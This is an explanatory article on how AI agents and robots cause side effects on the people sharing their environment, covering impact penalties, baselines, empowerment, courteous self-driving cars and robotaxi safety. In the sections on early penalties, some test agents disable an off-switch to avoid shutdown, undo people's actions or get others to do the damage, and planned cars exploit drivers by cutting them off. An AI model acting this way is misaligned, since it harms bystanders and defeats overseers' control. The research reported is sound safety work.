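# Avoiding side effects on other agents and people who share an AI agent's environment

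## What it means to harm others by accident in a shared environment

In AI safety, side effects are changes an AI agent makes to the world that are not part of its objective. Some affect people who had no part in setting the task. For example, several students might share a kitchen with a robot whose job is to make a salad. The robot fetches the ingredients from the fridge, prepares the salad and leaves. Its objective doesn't include closing the fridge door, and the robot leaves it open. The rest of the food spoils, so the next student who comes in to cook has no ingredients.

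Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) ran this kitchen as a small simulation in *Be Considerate*. Their robot loses one point for every action it takes, including closing the door. Leaving the door open is therefore the best solution to the problem as the designer posed it, not a malfunction. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described the general mechanism in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda for the field. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives the rest no value, so an agent that optimises it may disrupt the rest for even a tiny gain on its task. They classed the result as an accident, meaning that a system built for a task the designer had in mind produced harmful results the designer did not expect.

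Such accidents happen outside simulations too. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and locked onto it. It also describes a self-driving car that drives through puddles at full speed and soaks pedestrians, because it minimises travel time and its model doesn't account for splashing them. Software agents can also get in each other's way. *ClashBench* (2026) gives an agent a harmless task on a computer where other useful work is going on, and checks whether the agent succeeded by interfering with that work.

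Below, the *acting agent* is the AI agent whose behaviour the designer can shape (the robot in this example), and *others* are the people and agents who share its environment (the students).

### States, rewards and values

Most of the research describes the kitchen as a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. A *state* is a complete description of the kitchen at one moment: the fridge door open or shut, the salt on the counter or on the shelf. An *action* is anything the agent can do in one step, such as taking the salt or closing the door, and a transition function gives the probability of each next state. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The *reward* is the number that the agent receives after each step. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts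 than an immediate one. The discounted sum of all future rewards is the *return*, and the *value function* of a policy $\pi$ gives the return that the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k+1}\;\middle|\;s_t=s\right]$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward for the next step, $r_{t+2}$ is the reward for the step after that, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the possible random outcomes while the agent follows $\pi$.

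The harm to the student who cooks next can be measured as a drop in her value function, which is not part of the robot's reward. Suppose each action gives her a reward of −1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and she needs three actions to finish. Her value is then −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. If the robot, being tall, has put the salt on the top shelf, she needs a fourth action and her value drops to −3.44. If the food has spoilt and she keeps searching forever, it drops to −10.

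Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues simplify the situation by assuming that others follow fixed policies and start only when the acting agent has finished. They chose this deliberately, reasoning that a robot in a real kitchen cannot make people cooperate and has to be considerate on its own.

### Side effects and externalities

*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) defines a side effect as any change in the real world that executing a plan causes and that the goal does not explicitly prescribe. The change can be good or bad, so an oven that the robot leaves warm and a fridge that it leaves open are both side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues use the term *negative side effects* for undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. They classify these by severity, reversibility and several other properties, including whether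 the agent can observe them. However, a robot may observe a scratch it has made on a wall and still have no information that anyone minds.

Researchers also focus on different causes of side effects, and the cause determines the remedy. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) covers only side effects that would remain even if an oracle supplied the best possible policy for the given reward. The open fridge is an example, since a more capable robot would also leave it open. Saisubramanian and colleagues emphasize incomplete knowledge. The vacuum cleaner in South Korea needed better perception, since changing its reward would not have helped unless it could also distinguish hair from dust.

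CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Market successes and failures* defines a negative externality as a negative effect of an economic decision on other people that the decision-maker does not take into account. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, gives the usual example of pollution. The polluter counts only its private costs, not the neighbours' medical bills or the lost tourism, and so produces too much. Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax polluters by the amount of the harm. Ronald Coase replied in 1960 that the parties can bargain instead, which works if property rights are clear, bargaining is cheap and neither side knows more than the other. The next student is not in the kitchen while the robot cooks, so they cannot bargain with it. Designers of considerate agents have in effect followed Pigou by counting harm to others against the agent's reward.

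Side effects and externalities overlap, but they are not the same. A change is a side effect if the objective leaves it out, and an externality if it falls on someone else and the decision-maker does not count it. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) describes a robot that clears a table by throwing things over its shoulder and then no longer knows where they are. If nobody else uses the room, this is a side effect but not an externality. If the kitchen robot is told to make an omelette, breaking eggs is not a side effect, because the order covers it. But if it uses the last eggs in the house without counting the loss to the next student, it creates an externality that avoiding every side effect would not prevent.

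Amodei and colleagues described avoiding side effects as a proxy for what people care about, which is avoiding negative externalities, and observed that an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes. In *Be Considerate*, for example, a robot turns on the oven before leaving, which saves two steps for the next student, who wants to bake cookies. Pleasing everyone is difficult, however, because a change that suits one person may hinder another. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) takes the externality view further and objects that the parties have very unequal power. Some of the harms also arise before any agent acts, such as those to the hidden workers whose labour goes into building an AI system, and a better reward function does not help these workers.

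### Penalising change

A designer could add the fridge door to the objective, then the salt, then the peanut traces on the worktop, and would never reach the end of the list. Amodei and colleagues therefore discussed penalising change as such. The argument for this is that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to hurt than to help. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the *impact penalty* in a general form. At every step the agent receives

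$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\cdot d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that the agent has brought about, $s'_{t+1}$ is a *baseline* state for comparison, $d$ measures how far the two lie apart, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the deviation counts.

Suppose the robot earns 50 points for making the omelette and loses one for closing the fridge, ignoring any points lost through other actions. A fridge full of spoilt food and a few broken eggs each count once as a deviation of 1. With any penalty weight $\beta$ between 1 and 49, the robot closes the door and still makes the omelette. Krakovna and colleagues mean to separate intended effects from side effects in this way, with a penalty that outweighs a small saving of effort but not the reward for the task. In practice, the range of useful weights may be very small and hard to find safely, according to a warning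 by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who had earlier worked on low-impact AI, cited by Lindner and colleagues. A designer who starts with a high weight and lowers it in fixed steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

The trade-off also appears in current language models. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that grant each other favours, some of which harm an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm among favours set as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the agents also granted fewer favours overall (70.5%, down from 77.5%), and the requesters' success fell by the same amount, so the agents became safer partly by helping less. Automatic reports of errors caused by earlier actions seemed to let agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do it.

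The baseline settles which changes count against the agent. Three are common:

- The *initial-state baseline* is the kitchen as the robot found it.
- The *inaction baseline* is the kitchen as it would be now if the robot had never acted.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the kitchen as it would be now if the robot had done everything it did up to the previous step and then nothing at this one.

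If a housemate eats the last yoghurt while the robot is cooking, the initial-state baseline penalizes the robot for the missing yoghurt. This is one reason the first penalties failed when other people were present. Inaction also has more than one meaning. Armstrong and Levinstein meant a world in which nobody ever deployed the agent, whereas later authors mean an agent that is there and does nothing. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent's mere presence can influence an environment, as a robot parked in front of the fridge would. Doing nothing can also cause harm. Amodei and colleagues mention an agent that stops while carrying a heavy box, and Lindner and colleagues mention a car whose driving software goes idle on the motorway.

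Choosing $d$ requires a value judgement about which changes matter, and for whom. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, compared with an idle plant. The system picks a reaction with high output and little waste, but that waste may be mostly toxic, although another reaction would have released only harmless substances such as oxygen. Adjusting the penalty's weight does not fix this, because a high weight shuts the plant down and any lower weight leaves the risk of toxic waste. The same penalty would also discourage the system from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it could do so at no cost.

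### Four things to protect

A designer might protect any of four things for the students in the kitchen. The first is their *welfare*, or how well things go for them. Their value functions express it, and the considerate reward of later work adds it to the acting agent's own reward. The other three are the *goals they can still reach* if they try, their *influence over events*, and their *beliefs and preferences*.

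The usual measure of influence is *empowerment*, the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and its future state. Roughly, it measures in bits how much the agent can determine what happens by choosing its actions. If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about, so a student who can turn the contents of the fridge into any of eight dishes has three bits. Empowerment doesn't measure how much those outcomes matter. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses, which provides only one bit of empowerment because the agent can either press it or not.

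Suppose the robot now uses up the lettuce but leaves behind some stock. The student can no longer make a salad, but she can make a soup that was impossible before. She can still make eight dishes, so her empowerment is still three bits, but she has lost a goal. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point with an example where a robot replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase. Empowerment may stay the same even though the vase is destroyed. Whether the student is worse off depends on what she wanted to make. If she wanted soup, she is better off. The salt on the top shelf is the reverse case, because she can still make every dish but each one takes her longer.

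Reachability also depends on whose abilities the designer considers. In another of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' simulated kitchens, the robot's cooking leaves traces of peanut. The robot could cook there again after a quick clean, which takes one step. The next student is allergic and cannot start until somebody disinfects the kitchen, which takes two steps.

Beliefs can change while the physical situation stays the same. *Epistemic Side Effects* describes a kitchen with a wet floor and a sign warning of it. A robot taking a shortcut knocks the sign over. The floor is no wetter, but the next person believes it is dry and slips. People can also lose knowledge while their beliefs stay the same. If the robot moves the plates to another cupboard, a student who still believes they are in the old one is now wrong.

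True beliefs are not always good for people either. If the robot leaves a cupboard open, the student learns that there is food in it but not that the food has expired, so she eats it and falls ill. She would have stayed well if she had believed, falsely, that the cupboard was empty. A designer who cares only about her welfare would have the robot shut the cupboard and leave her believing it is empty. A designer who thinks false beliefs are bad in themselves has a reason to object, so the two will sometimes want the robot to act differently.

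An agent can change the very preferences used to judge whether it has harmed someone. Suppose the robot cooks everything very salty and the students come to like it that way, an *induced preference shift*. They can still get every dish, they influence events as much as before, and they may be fully informed about the salt. They are worse off by their old tastes but not by their new ones. A value function cannot settle which tastes to judge by, because it takes one set of preferences as given.

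## Robots that plan their movements around people, from 2007

Motion planning, which computes a robot's path from one place to another, was an early field to consider the robot's effects on people nearby. A conventional planner looks for a short path without collisions and treats a person as an obstacle, like a chair. Its path can be safe but unpleasant for people, for example if the robot passes close behind someone who hasn't noticed it.

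### Costs for closeness and surprise

Sisbot, Marin-Urias and colleagues (2007) addressed this in *A Human Aware Mobile Robot Motion Planner*. Their planner lays a grid over the floor and gives each cell a cost for the discomfort that the robot would cause there. Three things contribute:

- The *safety cost* is highest next to a person and falls with distance. It extends further around someone who is sitting, because they cannot move away as easily as someone who is standing.
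- The *visibility cost* rises with the effort a person would need to bring the robot into view. A cell in front of them is cheap, and a cell behind their back is expensive.
- The *hidden-zone cost* applies behind walls and furniture, where the robot could suddenly emerge and startle someone. It is higher the closer the cell is to the person.

One way to combine the safety and visibility costs is a weighted sum:

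$$c(x,y)=w_1\,c_{\text{safety}}(x,y)+w_2\,c_{\text{visibility}}(x,y)$$

If an obstacle hides a cell from the person, the planner uses the hidden-zone cost for that cell instead of the visibility cost. It then runs A*, a standard search algorithm, to find the path with the lowest total cost.

Suppose a robot has to get past someone reading in an armchair. The path behind the chair is 8 cells long, the path in front is 12, and each cell adds one point for distance. On either path, four cells are close enough to the reader to add 2 points each for safety. The four behind the chair also add 3 points each for visibility. With both weights at 1, the path behind totals 8 + 8 + 12 = 28 points and the path in front totals 12 + 8 = 20, so the robot takes the longer path in front. If the designer sets the visibility weight to 0, the path behind totals 16 points and the robot takes that one instead.

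These costs depend on where people are and which way they face, but not on what they want to do. A robot could keep a comfortable distance from everyone in the room and still block a doorway that one of them needs to use.

### The freezing robot problem

In a moving crowd, the planner also has to predict where people will go. Trautman and Krause (2010) showed in *Unfreezing the Robot* that once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner finds every way forward unsafe, and the robot halts or makes unnecessary evasive manoeuvres. They called this the *freezing robot problem*.

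It is tempting to blame poor predictions. The further ahead a planner looks, the less certain it is where each person will be, until the places they might occupy fill the whole corridor. But Trautman and Krause found that neither the quality of the individual predictions nor their uncertainty had much to do with the problem. Let $f$ stand for the paths that people will take, $f^{R}$ for the robot's path, and $J$ for the cost of the combination. A planner that must commit to a path before it knows $f$ cannot do better on average than one that knows $f$ in advance:

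$$\min_{f^{R}}\,\mathbb{E}_{f}\big[J(f^{R},f)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{f}\Big[\min_{f^{R}}J(f^{R},f)\Big]$$

The right-hand side is the cost with perfect prediction, and in a dense crowd it may still be too high for the robot to move. For example, if four people walk towards the robot side by side with no gap wide enough for it, the planner finds no way through, even with a perfect forecast of their paths. In reality they would probably step aside, but the planner doesn't account for this because it treats their paths as fixed, whatever the robot does.

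The remedy was to predict the paths of the robot and the people together. Interacting Gaussian processes, one such method, forecasts each path separately, then multiplies the forecasts by a term that makes any combination unlikely if two paths come too close. In the most probable combinations, everyone gives way a little, and the robot follows its path from one of these.

In 2013, Trautman, Ma and colleagues extended the method in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* and tested it in 488 runs among real pedestrians. At densities near one person per square metre, it performed about as well as a human steering the robot remotely. A planner that did not expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

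A robot that freezes in a busy corridor also gets in other people's way. However, a robot that expects cooperation gets through partly because people move aside for it, and the method does not penalize the robot for the effort this takes them.

### Planners that use people's reactions

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) went further in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. Their self-driving car works out how a human driver will react to each of its possible manoeuvres, and picks the manoeuvre whose outcome is best for the car. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, wrote this kind of planning as two nested problems. Let $u_R$ be a sequence of steering and speed commands for the robot car, $u_H$ the same for the human driver, and $C_R$ and $C_H$ their costs. The driver responds to the car's plan as well as possible, and the car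 plans with that response in mind:

$$g(u_R)=\arg\min_{u_H}C_H(u_R,u_H),\qquad u_R^{*}=\arg\min_{u_R}C_R\big(u_R,\,g(u_R)\big)$$

This solves the freezing problem, because the car can expect the driver to make room. But it also gives the car a reason to force the driver to do so, since cutting in front of someone who will brake to avoid a collision is safe for the car and saves it time. Sun and colleagues noted that cars with such planners had begun to cut people off and to inch forward at intersections to go first. Selfish objectives had caused little trouble in earlier cars, which predicted what people would do and stayed out of their way, but they became a problem once planners could take advantage of how people react to the car.

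Some planners influence drivers on purpose. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes a simulated car that tests how fast the driver behind it wants to go. Watching alone wouldn't reveal this, because a driver stuck behind the car has to match its speed. If the driver wants to go faster than a set limit (23 metres per second in the simulation), the car looks for the widest gap in the next lane, then slows down and blocks the driver, who changes lanes. This is meant to help fast drivers into a suitable gap, but it works by slowing their current lane. A driver who had a reason to stay in that lane, such as an approaching exit, would be worse off.

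### The courtesy term

Sun and colleagues kept the planner and changed the objective. Their car minimises

$$C_R=C_R^{\text{self}}+\lambda_c\,C_R^{\text{court}},\qquad C_R^{\text{court}}=\max\{0,\;C_H-C_H^{\text{alt}}\}$$

$C_R^{\text{self}}$ covers the car's own safety, speed, comfort and progress. $C_H$ is the driver's cost under the car's plan, and $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is the lowest cost the driver could have had in some alternative situation. The car's total cost therefore includes the inconvenience it adds for the driver, weighted by $\lambda_c$. Because of the maximum with zero, making the driver better off than in the alternative does not reduce the car's cost. Sun and colleagues justified this with prospect theory, a psychological theory of choice in which losses affect people more than gains of the same size.

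In an example with invented numbers, a car is trying to merge into a lane where a driver is going 20 metres per second and would like to stay at that speed. The driver's penalty at each of three time steps is the square of the difference between their actual speed and 20, so it would be 0 without interference.

| Manoeuvre | Driver's speeds (m/s) | Driver's added cost | Car's own cost | Total, $\lambda_c=0$ | Total, $\lambda_c=1$ | Total, $\lambda_c=10$ |
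|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in with a small gap | 18, 16, 18 | 24 | 10 | 10 | 34 | 250 |
| Speed up, then merge with a large gap | 19, 19, 20 | 2 | 16 | 16 | 18 | 36 |
| Wait and merge behind | 20, 20, 20 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The selfish car cuts in. Once $\lambda_c$ is above about 0.27 it leaves a large gap, and above 7 it merges behind the driver.

Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations at one-tenth scale. When both cars started at 0.85 metres per second, the selfish car merged with a small gap, forcing the driver to brake. As $\lambda_c$ rose, the gap widened until the driver could keep their speed. When both started at 0.9 metres per second, the courteous car slowed and merged behind the driver. In another simulation, a selfish car turning left at an intersection made an oncoming driver brake, while the courteous one waited in the middle until the driver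 passed.

#### Choosing the alternative

The alternative plays the same role as the baseline of an impact penalty, but it concerns how well the driver could do rather than the state of the world. Sun and colleagues tried three:

- The robot car is not on the road at all.
- The robot car does whatever helps the driver most.
- The robot car carries on as before, for instance by holding its speed.

In the merging example, all three alternatives give the same result because the driver would continue undisturbed in each. The results differ if a driver wants to turn right into a road where the robot car is approaching from the left. Suppose the car loses 5 points and the driver 12 if the car goes first, the car loses 9 and the driver nothing if the car gives way, and $\lambda_c$ is 1. If the alternative is a car that carries on, the driver would have lost 12 points anyway. Going first then adds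 no inconvenience and counts as a loss of 5, compared with 9 for giving way, so the car goes first. If the alternative is an absent or helpful car, the driver would have lost nothing, so going first counts as a loss of 17 and the car gives way. The simulated cars behaved the same way.

If the alternative is a perfectly helpful car, the car chooses exactly as if it were counting the driver's entire cost. $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is fixed while the car compares plans, so subtracting it lowers the cost of every plan equally and cannot change which is best unless the maximum with zero applies. The maximum applies only when a plan leaves the driver better off than the alternative would, and no plan can leave the driver better off than a perfectly helpful car would. Sun and colleagues had rejected counting the entire cost because it would penalize the car for inconvenience it had not caused and might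 make it too cautious.

*Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic*, a 2021 paper on automated cars followed by human drivers, used a simpler reference point. It assumes that drivers want to travel at the speed limit and penalizes the car for the squared difference between the limit and the speed of the driver behind. This needs no model of an alternative situation, but the penalty is wrong for a driver who prefers to go slower.

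#### Courtesy to one driver at another's expense

One simulation shows how courtesy to one person can harm another. An obstacle blocked the robot car's lane on a two-way road, so the car had to cross into the path of an oncoming human driver. A selfish robot car pulled out and made the driver brake, while a courteous one waited. Sun and colleagues then added another vehicle behind the robot car, which might itself pull out and hold up the driver. With a high enough $\lambda_c$, the robot car backed up to block this vehicle until the driver had passed. The courtesy term covered only the human driver, so it didn't penalize the robot car for obstructing the other vehicle. Sun and colleagues thought this behaviour might be impractical on real roads, but useful where people have priority over other autonomous agents. They left courtesy towards several people at once to future work.

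#### Are human drivers courteous?

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the courtesy term describes how people drive. They took 153 recorded left lane changes on Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California, and used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an objective from behaviour. They learned two cost functions from 100 of the lane changes, one with the courtesy term and one without, and compared the paths each produced with the real paths in the other 53. The function with the courtesy term produced paths that were closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind.

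The comparison used lane changes held out from the learning, so the better fit is not simply the result of an extra parameter. But courtesy may not explain all of the improvement. Adding the courtesy term also changed the other weights, and the weight on the car's own jerky acceleration rose from 580 to 67,000. Some of the smoother merging may reflect a preference for a comfortable ride.

Even with a perfect model of human drivers, designers would have to decide how courteous a car should be. Sun and colleagues suggested that designers might set $\lambda_c$ higher than people do, particularly when the car is empty, but said the right value was hard to determine. Drivers may also take advantage of a car they know will give way.

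### Measuring how robots treat people

By the 2020s, researchers had many methods for moving robots among people but little agreement on how to compare them. In February 2025, Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues proposed a common definition in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*. Under this definition, a socially navigating robot reaches its own goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of the people and other robots around it is no worse, and perhaps better.

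They broke the definition down into eight principles: safety, comfort, legibility (others can tell what the robot is trying to do), politeness, compliance with social norms, understanding of other agents, proactivity and suitability for the context. The first seven can serve as additional objectives, and the context determines their weights. A robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor, for example, may be less polite than one delivering the hospital's mail.

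A considerate robot should sometimes be proactive instead of giving way. If every driver at a four-way intersection waits for the others, nobody moves until someone goes first or signals another to go. Francis and colleagues cite research on self-driving cars in which assertive behaviour was effective, and even desirable when others expected it.

Some of these principles are much easier to measure than others. A simulator can count collisions, or how often a robot enters someone's personal space, for which Francis and colleagues give an example radius of 1.2 metres. Other measures record how far pedestrians deviate from their course and how much they slow down, which comes close to the added cost in the courtesy term. Measuring comfort and politeness generally requires asking people or observing their reactions. In an online study where participants ranked videos of a robot passing someone,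 following social norms had the greatest effect. Video studies are easier to arrange than real encounters, but participants do not have to move around the robot themselves.

The choice of test participants also matters. Attendees at the symposium behind the guidelines reported that people unfamiliar with robots tolerated fewer errors than robot researchers did, and that the staff who look after robots every day tolerated the most. The evidence was anecdotal, but it suggests that testing a robot on colleagues would make it look more acceptable than strangers would find it.

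#### Empowerment as a measure

Other researchers have measured people's freedom of movement instead of their comfort. Their measure is empowerment, which is how much a person's actions can influence their own future. In *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a robot receives a reward for preserving the empowerment of the people nearby. A robot that maximised its own empowerment would instead push people away to keep more actions available to itself.

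*In Search of a Lost Metric* (Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues, 2025) used human empowerment to evaluate robots that had not been trained for it. In the simulation, people and a robot start on a circle and cross to the opposite side, so they all converge on the centre. Neural networks estimate each person's empowerment, meaning how much their movements influence what they will then find around them. The estimate fell as people approached the centre and recovered as they moved apart, and it was lower in larger crowds. A standard measure of discomfort stayed at zero until a close encounter and then jumped, so it did not reflect the gradual loss of room beforehand.

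Baddam and colleagues ran 500 trials with each of four navigation methods. Two of the methods, including one that drove the robot in a straight line at constant speed, had average empowerment scores that differed significantly from those of every other method. A robot that often hits people can still score well, because a collision ends the trial and the score is an average over the time before it. The straight-line robot reached its goal within the time limit and without a collision in only 5% of trials, compared with 99% for the most successful method. Baddam and colleagues therefore treat empowerment as a complement to success rates.

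The score also includes the crowding that people cause one another, so its value alone is a poor measure of the robot's own effect. The simulated people all used the same collision-avoidance program, and no human subjects took part. Baddam and colleagues called for user studies to test whether the measure matches what people find considerate.

### Robotaxis

Robotaxis plan their movements around people on public roads. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, provides more than half a million rides a week. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported the company's results from more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. According to the company, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than human drivers, 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

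An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so older miles may not describe the cars now on the road.

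On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said neither incident had caused a collision or an injury. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and to changes by the company, but its cars continued to enter construction zones. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

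Crash records are good evidence about safety but very weak evidence about considerateness. In the merging example, the driver loses 24 points when the car cuts in, but there is no crash to record. A fleet could have a low crash rate because its cars are courteous, or because other drivers brake in time. In the freeway incidents, nobody was hurt, but the cars interfered with arrangements that people had made to work safely or control traffic. These incidents don't show that Waymo's cars are less considerate than human drivers, because the reports give no rate per mile and no comparison with people who drive into closures. To make that comparison, regulators would need records of how often other drivers brake hard because of a robotaxi, and how long the cars block lanes or hold up road crews.

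## The first side-effect penalties and the trouble with other agents, 2016 to 2019

A car designed to be courteous to other drivers needs a model of those drivers. Researchers in AI safety wanted a more general penalty that would work even if nobody had modelled the people nearby or listed the things a robot might damage. The penalties they proposed from 2016 to 2019 treated people as part of the environment, like furniture. As a result, some agents interfered with what people were doing, and others overlooked losses that only people suffered.

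### Undoing what people do

The simplest penalty measures how far the world has moved from its initial state. Amodei and colleagues called this approach very naive, because the agent would resist every source of change, including natural processes and the actions of other agents.

Suppose the kitchen robot earns 20 points for making a salad and loses 5 for each utensil that is out of its original place when the robot finishes. While the robot is chopping lettuce, a student takes a pan from the shelf and puts it on the stove. The robot would lose one point for the effort of putting the pan back.

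| Robot's choice | Reward minus effort | Total, compared with the initial state | Total, compared with inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the pan on the stove | 20 | 20 − 5 = 15 | 20 − 0 = 20 |
| Put the pan back on the shelf | 19 | 19 − 0 = 19 | 19 − 5 = 14 |

If the comparison is with the initial state, the robot puts the student's pan away. If she gets it out again, the robot has the same reason to put it back.

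Krakovna and colleagues used a simulated sushi restaurant to show that a side-effect penalty can make an agent interfere with a person more than it would with no penalty. A dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and one of the two equally long routes there knocks the dish off the belt. On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 means taking the customer's food away, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. An agent scored 0 with either of two penalties that compared what it could still do with what it could do in the initial state. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can never again reach a state in which the sushi exists, so the penalised agent knocked the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

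### Comparing with inaction

Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing removes this incentive. The student would have taken the pan anyway, so the robot gets no penalty for leaving it on the stove, and putting it back now counts as a side effect. In the sushi restaurant, every penalty that used an inaction baseline scored close to 1.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, found the same pattern in a test where a pallet is moving towards a person. Of the seven agents they compared, only the one whose penalty used the initial state blocked the pallet. They explained that using the initial state as the baseline means assuming the world is already arranged well when the agent arrives, while the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, allows for people who keep rearranging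 things in response to the agent.

The choice of baseline matters when the agent's task is to help someone. Turner and colleagues imagine a robot that earns a reward for rescuing things people have thrown away by mistake. If the robot is penalized for differences from a world where it never acted, it may rescue a vase, collect its reward and then throw the vase away again, because the vase would have been gone without it. Under the stepwise baseline, doing nothing after the rescue leaves the vase safe, so the robot has no reason to dispose of it.

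An agent with an inaction baseline also has to predict what people would have done if it had not acted. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect simulator, and the customer in their environment ate whatever arrived. In a real kitchen, a robot would again have a reason to put the pan back if it wrongly predicted that the student would have left it on the shelf.

#### Resisting shutdown

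A person who switches the agent off also changes its environment, and an inaction baseline alone does not stop the agent from resisting. In another test by Turner and colleagues, the agent shuts down unless it disables an off-switch within the first two steps. The best result is for the agent to leave the switch alone, even though it then fails its task. Only two of the seven agents left the switch alone.

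Some of the others failed because their penalties counted only losses of ability. An agent that stays on can do more than one that has shut down, so disabling the switch did not count as a loss. The two successful agents were also penalized for gains in ability, and they looked far enough ahead to compare staying on with being off. However, Krakovna and colleagues noted that penalizing gains can make it harder for an agent to make changes that people want.

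#### Getting others to do the damage

Turner's blog post *Towards a New Impact Measure* describes a dilemma about responsibility. An agent that is penalized for every effect on the world, whoever causes it, has a reason to stop other agents from producing effects. If the agent can identify other agents' effects and is not penalized for them, it has a reason to get those agents to cause effects on its behalf. For example, a robot that would be penalized for throwing out a student's leftovers might persuade her housemate to do it.

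### Whose abilities count

Better baselines did not change what the penalties measured. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how many states the agent can still reach, and how quickly. Let $N_\pi(x;y)$ be the number of steps it takes the agent to get from state $x$ to state $y$ under policy $\pi$, and let $\gamma_r$ be a discount factor of at most 1. The reachability of $y$ from $x$, and the resulting deviation $D$ of the current state $c$ from the baseline state $b$, are

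$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],\qquad D(c,b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y}\max\{0,\;R(b;y)-R(c;y)\}$$

where $n$ is the number of possible states. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all of them.

*Attainable utility preservation*, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with a set of auxiliary rewards, which stand for other things the agent might have been asked to do. For each auxiliary reward $R_i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the return the agent could get if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued $R_i$ as well as possible. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the penalty is

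$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

The agent rescales and weights this value, then subtracts it from its reward. Both formulas measure only what the acting agent could do with its own body and actions, so they leave out a student's abilities.

These penalties may still benefit people. Turner and colleagues tested their agents in a room where a person was pacing. The agent with no penalty walked straight to its goal and bumped into the person, which removed them from the simulation. Every agent with a penalty avoided this. The auxiliary rewards were random numbers attached to states, and removing the person made every state that included them unreachable, so the penalty discouraged it just as it would have discouraged breaking a vase.

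The argument for measuring only the agent's abilities is that different goals often depend on the same things. Spilt paint hinders anyone who needs a clean factory floor, and broken equipment hinders everyone who would have used it. Turner and colleagues found that as few as five random auxiliary rewards prevented side effects, which suggests that being able to achieve one goal goes along with being able to achieve many others. If people and the agent can do roughly the same things, the agent's losses are a reasonable guide to theirs.

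#### The salt on the top shelf

An agent's own options are an unreliable guide to other agents' options when their abilities differ. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues give the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf. The robot can still use the object, but shorter agents may not be able to.

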